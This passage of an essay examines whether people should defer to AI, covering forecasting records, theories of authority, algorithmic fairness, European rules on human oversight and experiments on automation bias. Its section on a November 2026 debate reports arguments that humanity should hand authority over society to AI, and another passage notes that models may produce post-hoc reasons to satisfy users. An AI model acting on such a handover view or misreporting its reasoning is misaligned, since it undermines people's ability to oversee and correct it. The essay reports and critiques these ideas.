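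Forecasting is a good field for comparing people with current AI because the answers don't exist yet when forecasters make their predictions, and everyone later finds out who was right. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly matches a team of professional forecasters against a team of AI programs known as bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's scores. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

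| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

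Other comparisons from 2026 had similar results. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported results from a benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* in the Hindustan Times.

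When a professional forecaster and a bot are equally accurate, the track-record argument is no reason for either to defer to the other. Most people still have a reason to defer to either one, since few people forecast as well as a professional. But bots vary too much in accuracy for people to defer to AI in general. The summer's ten best bots scored −0.26 as a team, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Someone who wants to rely on a bot needs scores like these to find a good one.

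In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company recalls thinking that people had an advantage in their feel for how things tend to go. The forecaster now suspects that people often use judgement as a substitute for research they have no time to do. The company's program, by contrast, read official Ethiopian documents in Amharic to find election results for one question. The programs still sometimes misapply probability and express too much confidence, as people do. The forecaster's account partly answers the complaint that Weizenbaum never explained what judgement is, by suggesting that at least some of it is a shortcut that a fast enough machine does not need.

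Top forecasters also use AI to find information, so contests between professionals and bots may partly compare people who have AI with AI alone.

### When no outcome arrives

Forecasting tournaments choose questions that will have a clear answer within months. Many questions people bring to a machine never get a clear answer. If a surgeon removes a kidney stone by one method, nobody will see how the same patient would have done with another. A judge may pass sentences for 30 years without any event that shows which were fair.

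In such cases the first premise of the track-record argument has no direct support, because there is no record. Bail is an intermediate case, since outcomes are missing only for the defendants whom judges detain. Even so, Angelova and colleagues calculated that, without using the random assignment of judges, they could have put the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what they assumed about the detained defendants.

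Developers often fill the gap by scoring a machine against experts' opinions. Suppose experts are right about 85% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and a machine agrees with them on 95%. The machine's true accuracy could be anywhere from 80%, if the experts are right in every disagreement, to 90%, if the machine is. A machine that scores 95% could therefore be worse than the experts or better. The electroshock study had a related flaw, because hospital staff judged whether the treatment had worked. This probably made the psychiatrists' predictions look more accurate than they were, although the scale still did better.

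A machine's good record on questions that have answers is some evidence that it is reliable on similar questions that don't. A system that predicts election results well is probably a good source on politics, but it may be a poor one on whether an electoral system is just. Lange's first condition, which requires the question to lie within the area where people have validated the machine, would rule out deferring to it by default on that question. People can still judge any argument the machine offers on its merits.

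Human experts, like the machine, have no track record on questions of fairness. A judge with 30 years' experience has never had a sentence scored for it. If people should listen to the judge rather than the machine on such questions, or the reverse, the reason must be something other than accuracy.

### Authority or instrument

Some philosophers reject the popular analogy between AI and human experts. Eloïse Boisseau argues against it in a 2026 paper, and in the abstract of a talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she objects to the "unscrupulous" way people present artificial systems as able to make decisions or issue diagnoses. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They think AI may be a new kind of case, both a scientific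 instrument and an expert. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, similarly argues that instruments which learn blur the boundary between instruments and agents, but does not conclude that AI is an agent in any strong sense.

In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue that high accuracy does not oblige people to rely on a system, and that AI cannot have genuine expertise. They allow AI a weak form of authority in certain contexts, according to *New Publication*, a notice about the paper from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine.

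In *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025) start from Dylan Popowicz's view that a doctor's authority comes from training in a sound method of inquiry. On this view, part of a doctor's job is to help patients understand what counts as a good reason for accepting a treatment. They argue that medicine looks for causes, whereas machine learning finds correlations and cannot check them against anything beyond its data. They conclude that, for now, medical AI should be one of medicine's tools, subject to the authority of medical practice.

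The philosopher Alex London points out that doctors prescribe lithium for mood disorders without knowing why it works. If doctors may rely on an unexplained drug, London sees no reason to reject an unexplained program that gives better results. Kerasidou and Kerasidou answer that medicine treats such gaps in understanding as problems to solve, and uses randomised trials to establish causes.

Their argument is stronger for some questions than for others. A doctor choosing between two treatments needs to know what each would cause, and the kidney stone table showed how badly correlations can mislead about that. A reliable correlation may be enough to tell whether a scan shows a tumour. Randomised trials also support their argument less than they suggest, because a trial can show that something works without showing why. The Swedish screening trial tested AI this way. If medical practice has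 the final word, that can include approving a program, and a doctor may then have good medical reasons to defer to the program about a particular scan.

Calling the program an instrument does not determine how much weight its output deserves. People defer to thermometers without thinking of them as experts, and the arithmetic in the scan example would be the same for a colleague, a program or a chemical test with a 90% record. The label matters more for what else people can expect from the source. A colleague can explain her reasons, notice that the doctor has asked the wrong question and be held responsible for a mistake. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* points out that people can rely on experts without believing them on their authority, and the same is possible with machines. The Swedish radiologists relied on software to decide how many of them should look at each mammogram, but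 they did not have to accept its assessment of which women had cancer.

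## Whether knowing better gives a right to decide

The last step in the case for the machine is that whoever knows better should decide. David Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls the move from knowledge to power the expert/boss fallacy. Being right about what the law should be gives other people a reason to listen, but they can still ask, in Estlund's words, "what makes you boss?"

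A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. A surgeon who is certain that an operation would help may not perform it on a competent adult who has refused. So medicine does not show that knowing better gives a right to decide, even though nobody would hold a vote on how to treat a heart attack and Estlund agrees that patients should defer to a good doctor. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis.

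Estlund accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know more of them than others. He objects that reasonable people can doubt who knows more. Suppose one religion is true and its followers know how everyone should live. If knowledge gave a right to rule, they could rule everyone who had honestly failed to see that they were right. Estlund thinks a justification for political power has to be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view among the people under it. This leaves out the crazy and the vicious, so a racist's refusal to accept equality should count for nothing.

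In a debate with Estlund in the online magazine Cato Unbound, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that "Because I know best" seemed a much better answer than "because there are more of us" (*The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, 2006). He also suspected that Estlund's test of acceptability came close to assuming that democracy is right. Estlund had already said in *On Bosses* (2006) that his question was not rhetorical and that some bosses are legitimate. Caplan's suspicion has some basis, because the test's result depends heavily on who counts as qualified, and Estlund does not fully specify who does.

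Accuracy still matters in Estlund's theory. A jury's verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, but only because trials tend to reach the right verdict. A coin toss would be just as fair to both sides, but nobody would think a jailer had to respect it. So a procedure has to be reasonably accurate, in a way that all qualified people can recognise, but it need not be the most accurate available. A machine that judged guilt better than juries do would not gain a jury's authority for that reason alone. This objection is strongest when someone claims that a machine knows what is just. It is weaker against a machine whose record is public and easy to check, such as a forecasting program, because people cannot easily find reasonable grounds to doubt its scores.

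### Authority as a service

The best reply to Estlund comes from Joseph Raz, whose idea of preemption supplied the track-record argument for deferring to a more accurate source when deciding what to believe. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, uses Raz's work to distinguish a theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from a practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, which he calls the service conception, is that an authority is justified by the help it gives to the people who obey it.

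*The Service Conception* sets out two of the conditions for legitimate authority. The normal justification thesis requires that a person follow the reasons she already has more closely by trying to obey the authority than by not trying. The independence condition requires that acting on those reasons matter more than deciding for herself. A service that picked better husbands than most women do might meet the first condition but would still fail the second.

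Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, gives an example in which Raz's theory works well. A passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and a doctor who cannot perform the resuscitation himself tells you what to do. You have a duty to help, and you will help best by following the doctor's orders, so you ought to do what he says because he says it. If equally good instructions came from a phone running a medical AI, then on Raz's account you ought to follow them for the same reason. People who say that a machine could never be owed obedience need to explain what is wrong with this case.

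The doctor's orders depend on a duty you already had, but a government's orders do not. A law on schooling, for example, requires parents to send their children to school whether or not they already have reason to. Whoever makes such laws has to weigh all the competing considerations, and so needs moral expertise as well as technical skill. Viehoff argues that authority based on this expertise would have to meet two further conditions, and is unlikely to meet both in a society with many moral outlooks.

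People must first be able to identify the expert, and must be better at that than at answering the original question. Suppose you answer some kind of question correctly 75% of the time. One machine is right 90% of the time and another is right 50% of the time. If you pick the better machine with probability q and then obey it, you will be right with probability

0.9q + 0.5(1 − q),

which is above 75% only if q is above 62.5%. For weather forecasts this is easy, because anyone can look up the scores. You can also tell whether a shoe fits without being able to make one. But to check a machine's moral record, you have to use the same moral judgement that you were hoping to replace.

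The second condition is that most people must converge on the same expert, because a country needs one law of property and one system of taxes. People with different moral views will reliably pick different experts. Language models from different developers already give different moral assessments of the same politicians, so a progressive and a conservative who each looked carefully for the wisest model might well choose different ones. Citizens could converge by obeying whichever system the state installed, without asking why, as small children obey their parents. Viehoff thinks this policy is very likely not worth adopting, and it would leave citizens with no protection if the state installed a bad system.

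Viehoff's argument also allows institutions to give machines authority. Giving an expert a job that already carries authority is different from having a duty to obey her because she is an expert. Voters may prefer knowledgeable candidates, and the people who design institutions may take expertise into account. A parliament could therefore let a program decide certain tax cases because the program is accurate. Its decisions would bind taxpayers because parliament had authorised them, and parliament could withdraw the authority without first proving that the program had become less accurate.

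*Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* raises a more basic objection, that the normal justification thesis fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. A dictator who gave slightly better directions than an elected parliament would meet Raz's first condition, yet few people would conclude that the parliament should resign. A defender of Raz can answer that people have reason to govern themselves, and that the independence condition protects this. This answer defends the theory, but it also means the theory no longer supports handing government to a machine.

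### Good decisions that citizens cannot follow

Even if a parliament authorises a program, citizens may be unable to understand the program's decisions. John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) discusses this problem. An algocracy is a system of governance in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit what people can do within the system. It can arise without robots seizing power. A tax authority, for example, might have software choose whom to audit only when an official asks, let it search all the time and issue court summonses that officials can stop, or leave officials out altogether.

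Danaher distinguishes two complaints about such systems. The first is that organisations gather people's data without their knowledge, which has led to a large body of privacy law. The second is opacity, meaning that nobody can follow the reasoning behind a decision. Keeping an official in charge does not solve the second problem. If the software selected a taxpayer using factors too complex for a person to understand, the official is in a poor position to question the choice.

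Danaher adapts an argument from Estlund. If decisions are legitimate when they produce good outcomes, and some people are better than others at finding those outcomes, then decisions would seem to be more legitimate if those people had the power. The same reasoning favours an algorithm that finds good outcomes better than people do. Danaher avoids this conclusion by holding that legitimacy depends on procedures as well as outcomes. Cruelty to witnesses would not make a court legitimate even if it made the verdicts more accurate, nor would treating everyone with respect if the verdicts were terrible. He is still pessimistic, because resisting these systems would mean giving up things that people value, including better decisions, and he doubts that there is a satisfactory way to restore human understanding to the process.

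One reply is that people already accept decisions they cannot understand, as patients do when they take lithium. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) accepts that this can be reasonable in medicine, where researchers can measure the accuracy of a machine's guidance in trials. Patients can also usually trust that their doctors share their goals. But these conditions are often missing when an institution uses software to exercise power. In the Child Benefit case, nobody had run a trial, and the parents wanted to keep their payments while HMRC wanted to find people who should not have them.

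Another reply is that a decision can be justified even if nobody explains how the machine reached it. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* answers that such a justification shows only that the decision itself was acceptable, not that the right body made it by a proper procedure. If a court clerk secretly sentenced a burglar to exactly the term a judge would have chosen, the sentence would be just in its content, but the burglar would still have a complaint. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) adds that the more an institution pervades people's lives, the more its authority should come from them. By that standard, the employees who design search and recommendation algorithms at private companies have far too little authority for their influence.

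*Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) doubts that the most powerful AI systems are understandable enough to meet even basic requirements of legitimacy. Recent models can at least write out reasons for a decision, which helps if those reasons led to the decision. It helps much less if the model produced them afterwards to satisfy the person asking.

But people do not always have to understand how a decision was made to contest it. Simon Pilbrow needed to know that a missing return flight had counted against him, and he needed somebody with the power to change the decision to look at his evidence. He did not need HMRC's code. An institution can provide both things he needed even when its software is complicated, as long as the decision depended on something a person can name. Danaher's worry is most serious when thousands of small correlations add up to a high score and no single fact would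 have changed the result.

### A dispute over values in the form of a dispute over data

Some disagreements about a machine's conclusions would remain even if everyone fully understood the machine and accepted all its figures. A well-known example is the dispute over COMPAS, commercial software that American courts have used to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 10, how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

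In 2016 ProPublica, whose data Marx, Calmon and Ustun later used, compared the risk scores that software had given more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they were arrested again in the next two years. Among defendants who were not arrested again, 45% of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against black people. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that a given score meant about the same thing for both groups. ProPublica's figures were correct, but it was also true that roughly six in ten people with medium or high scores were arrested again, whether they were black or white.

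In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained how that was possible. Her explanation uses three measures. Precision is the share of people flagged as high-risk who go on to reoffend. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the software fails to flag. The false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. Suppose that groups A and B each have 1,000 defendants, and that half of group A and 30% of group B will reoffend.

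| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, and will reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged, but will not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Precision | 300 of 500 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| Miss rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| False-positive rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

The software is equally precise for both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person in group A who is not going to reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a similar person in group B. This is not a quirk of the numbers. If a share p of a group reoffends, the precision is v and the miss rate is m, then the software correctly flags a share p(1 − m) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − v)/v wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of the group that will not reoffend gives Chouldechova's identity:

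false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

The false-positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.40 for group A and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.17 for group B. If v and m are the same for both groups but p differs, the false-positive rates must differ too, unless the software never flags anyone wrongly or never catches a reoffender.

A court that wanted equal false-positive rates would therefore have to give up one of the other equalities. It could lower group A's rate to 17% and keep the precision at 60%, but the software would then miss 74% of the reoffenders in group A. If it kept the miss rate at 40%, it would need a tool with a precision of 78% for group A, and a flag would then indicate a higher chance of reoffending in group A than in the other group.

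ProPublica and Northpointe could have measured each effect more accurately by studying more defendants, but that would not have settled whether a court owes people equal precision or equal false-positive rates. Precision matters to a judge who wants to know how likely the flagged defendant in front of her is to reoffend, while the false-positive rate matters to a defendant who is not going to reoffend and wants to know how likely the system is to flag him anyway.

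There is a good argument that equal meaning should come first. Calibration, which is closely related to equal precision, requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whichever group they belong to. A court that had a calibrated score but also wanted equal false-positive rates would generally need a different cut-off for each group, so it would detain one person and release another with the same risk. The false-positive rate also depends on who else is in the group. Suppose the police begin arresting people from group A for trivial offences, which adds 500 defendants who will not reoffend and whom the software does not flag. The false-positive rate for group A falls from 40% to 20%, although the software treats nobody differently. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that, of the usual statistical measures, only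 calibration is plausibly a requirement of fairness.

But calibration permits some unfair systems. A program that gave everyone in group A a 50% risk would be perfectly calibrated, since half of them reoffend, but it would treat the most harmless person in the group exactly like the most dangerous. The records also show arrests rather than crimes. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, a score that predicts arrests accurately will exaggerate how dangerous that group is. This last objection is factual, and better data on crime would help to answer it.

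The rest of the argument relies on principles, such as treating people with the same risk the same way, and nobody can tell from arrest records whether a principle is right. A language model might still produce a better argument for calibration than Hedden's. A more accurate machine would also leave less to dispute. With a precision of 95% and a miss rate of 5%, the false-positive rates in the example would be 5% and about 2%. Until software predicts crime that well, somebody has to choose who will bear its mistakes, and its accuracy does not determine who should.

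Courts have sometimes insisted on keeping that choice. A Wisconsin judge considered Eric Loomis's COMPAS score before sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis complained that he could not see how the software had weighed his answers, because the company treated the formula as a trade secret. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court upheld his sentence. It also ruled that judges may not let the score determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that reports containing scores must carry written warnings about the scores' limits.

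### What European law requires

European law goes further. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the organisation must still let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision. Legislation that authorises such decisions must include its own safeguards.

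The word "solely" seemed to let both a credit agency and a bank avoid Article 22 if the agency calculated a score by machine and a bank employee then turned down the loan. The EU's Court of Justice closed much of this gap on 7 December 2023, in a case about a lender that had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender is the one that refuses the loan.

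In a later case, from February 2025, a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of how her data had led to the result, and that handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. This partly answers Danaher, because an organisation will struggle to comply with the ruling if nobody can explain its system's decision about a particular person.

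The EU's AI Act instead regulates the design of the system. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI effectively while it is in use. High-risk uses include credit scoring, deciding on public benefits and helping judges apply the law. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias.

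As passed in 2024, the Act applied these requirements to such uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. So Article 14 has had little or no time to change how anyone works, and the older right in Article 22 may become narrower.

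Britain has already loosened its version with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most automated decisions that significantly affect people, as long as the organisation tells them about the decision and lets them contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so whether these safeguards apply depends on how that phrase is interpreted.

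The main objection to all these rules is that a human signature can be a formality. Suppose a caseworker has to approve 200 automated recommendations in an eight-hour day, which leaves her less than two and a half minutes for each. If her manager asks her to explain every rejection but never an approval, she will soon learn to approve them. The organisation can still truthfully say that a person made each decision. European data protection regulators anticipated this, and their guidance on Article 22 requires oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, not just a "token gesture".

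In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight. He argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask, and that the policies make matters worse by making faulty systems seem legitimate and shifting the blame for errors onto the person who signs off. He wanted agencies to show in advance that an algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works. The American bail judges who made more mistakes when they overruled an algorithm support part of his case.

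A defender of human decision-making can answer that accuracy isn't all that matters, because citizens can question a judge, appeal against her rulings and, in some places, vote her out. This is a good answer if the judge really makes the decision, but if she only signs the decision, the defendant gets neither the machine's accuracy nor a judge who can answer for the sentence.

### The argument of November 2026

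In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had just persuaded many of them that such systems were close. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. According to the report, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others think that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, which they say people should use if statistics show they are safer.

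Rival executives objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that asking people to give up all control over the future in return for a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Axios that people who work on AI safety very commonly expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

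Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his post. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. Taking a position close to Estlund's, he argued that even if they were right, which he doubts, a society should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He added that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

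He then distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He thought automating tasks could save many lives, but that there might have to be limits on AI that builds its own successors and on automation that destroys jobs too quickly. People might also want to keep some activities for themselves even if AI does them better. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Castro (2026) similarly suggests in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the executives may disagree less in practice than their language implies. Axios stood by its report.

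Amodei's earlier remarks do not clearly fall on one side of the distinction. In a New York Times interview in February, he said of decisions on which lives or safety depend that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. If he had emergency braking in mind, he was describing a task. Mills also cites a 2024 essay in which Amodei described one possible future economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. That is hard to see as anything but a form of government. According to the same report, he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

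The distinction is useful, but some cases fit both categories. Deciding a Child Benefit claim is a specific task that software could complete from start to finish, but it also exercises state power over a family. A better question may be what gives the system its power over the people it affects. Passengers choose to ride in a self-driving taxi, and although pedestrians in its path have made no such choice, they can at least look up the accident figures, and their elected government can ban the taxi.

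Estlund's theory could support a handover, but only where all qualified points of view can recognise the merits of the arrangement. He holds that if it would be wrong to refuse consent to an authority, that authority can bind people as though they had consented. So if it really became unethical to refuse an AI's control, the refusal might not count. People with qualified points of view might well agree that a machine brakes better than a driver, but they are much less likely to agree on a machine's claim to know who deserves what because, as Viehoff argues, people can check such a claim only against their own moral views.

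On 30 November, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations should agree on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he was most concerned about AI that could improve itself without human direction. He proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", under which people could tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts would check their work, and the public could be confident that AI serves good purposes. He also said that elected governments should shape the technology's future.

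The principle concerns human control but doesn't specify which humans should have it. Officials controlled the Child Benefit checks throughout. They chose the data, removed the payroll check and could have stopped the program on any day, but their control didn't help the families who lost their payments. In 1950, Wiener feared this kind of arrangement, in which some people use a machine to control the rest.

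## How people respond to machine advice

A rule that keeps people in control of a machine does little good if they accept whatever the machine reports. Since the 1990s, psychologists have been running experiments to test whether people do this.

### Early findings that point in different directions

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people sorted pictures of simulated tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A program gave some of them advice, which was wrong whenever the split was 40 to 60. People with this advice misclassified those samples more often than people who worked alone, although they could see the cells for themselves. They made almost no mistakes on the other samples, so the task was easy. After the advice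 stopped, they tended to keep making the same mistake.

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does better than people. In one of their experiments, participants used business students' application files to predict how well the students had done, and chose whether their pay would depend on their own predictions or a statistical model's. People who had seen the model make predictions, including errors, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had also seen it do better than a human forecaster.

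Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. Participants guessed, for example, how high a song would reach in the charts, then saw advice and could revise their guess. Everyone saw the same advice, but those who thought it came from an algorithm moved further towards it than those who thought it came from people. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes several measures of reliance, including the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves towards the advice as a proportion of the distance between it and their first guess. Someone who guesses 40th place, sees advice of 20th and settles on 30th has moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5.

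*Who's Sense is This?* (2026) suggests that people avoid algorithms when a bad decision could do harm, as in university admissions, and welcome them when little is at stake, as with pop songs. This is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in whether people had seen the algorithm make mistakes, which could explain the contrast equally well.

### Wrong answers to questions about films

When a machine is usually right, following its advice is sensible, so an experimenter cannot tell whether people who follow it are using good judgement or accepting it blindly. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, avoided this problem by choosing questions that the machine would get wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform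 in *Bend It Like Beckham* or of the turtle in the Italian cartoon *Momo*. Few people write about such details online, so language models often invent them, and the model used in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always did. Participants could leave any question blank or write that they did not know.

In the first experiment, people could ask the model each question as they went along. In the next three, anyone who asked for advice saw one of three wrong answers that the model had given earlier. In the last, participants saw the wrong answer whether or not they asked for advice. In the three largest experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining to answer.

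| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live model | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded answers | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2: people also rate their confidence | No | 17% | 1% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the stakes at each question | No | 32% | 2% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer appears unasked | No | 35% | 1% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% |

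When no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up an answer they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

Money made people somewhat more careful. They asked for advice less often, and in the third experiment they did so about 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3. With AI available, the share of right answers rose from 10% to 17% in the second experiment, from 11% to 16% in the third and from 7% to 14% in the fourth. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that having AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but they found no sign of this in any of the three experiments.

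Under these payment terms, people could expect to gain from answering only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. Declining every question would have avoided any loss, but based on the averages in the third experiment, a person without AI would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions, and a person with AI about 36 cents.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following this advice cannot count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool was unreliable, but the participants did not know that. They got no feedback, and a person who has found chatbots right about most facts has some reason to expect a right answer about a film. Their average confidence of 76 would have been about right for a source that is correct three times out of four, which suggests that they considered the model a good but not infallible source.

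The choice of questions also means that the fall in accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2% does not show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. If the model had usually been right, the same behaviour would have raised people's scores. Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, frequently answered five of the six questions correctly. The experiments did not test whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is good, though stopping would often be reasonable then.

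### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) compared how people treat right and wrong answers from a chatbot, in three experiments with 1,372 people. The experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others, each time with a short explanation.

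In the first experiment, people with access to a chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Those with the chatbot were also more confident, at 77 on a 100-point scale compared with 65 for those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from giving a tool a defined task, as people do with a calculator.

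The figure of 79.8% probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one that many people would have thought of anyway. People without a chatbot also got more than half the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. People did not consult the chatbot on nearly half the puzzles, so they asked it and adopted its wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles where it was wrong (0.528 × 0.798). Because the chatbot was right about half the time, people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, slightly more than people without it.

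People who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while people who did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit per puzzle lowered everyone's accuracy but had little effect on how often people who had asked for advice followed it when it was wrong.

### What people say and what they do

People often appear much more cautious in surveys. *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (2026) uses "algority" to mean a person's willingness to give an algorithm the authority they would otherwise give a human expert. In its survey, 610 people in Italy, most of them under 26, answered questions about imaginary situations ranging from choosing a route to judging a crime. The paper's discussion section describes decisions shared between people and AI as the preferred model for sensitive cases, but doesn't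 report how many respondents preferred them.

The survey is weak evidence that support for AI falls as moral stakes rise. People whose moral views gave more weight to authority were slightly less willing to let AI judge crimes, but the correlation was only −0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in answers. People who generally trusted automation were more willing to accept AI's judgement, and this link was about as strong for crimes (0.18) as for choosing a route (0.16). Respondents also answered between November 2022 and January 2024, when most of them probably had little experience of chatbots.

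Other research does find that people are wary of machines on moral questions. Shryock (2025), in *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds*, reports that people preferred human moral advisers to AI ones even when both gave the same advice. But this preference doesn't necessarily make AI advice less influential. In a 2026 dissertation, Wolff found that advice from an AI changed people's decisions as much as advice from a person, both on everyday moral choices and on dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. Preferences can also change after people experience a decision. In research reported in Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?*, participants generally preferred AI to make decisions but were happier with the decisions people made, regardless of how fair those decisions were.

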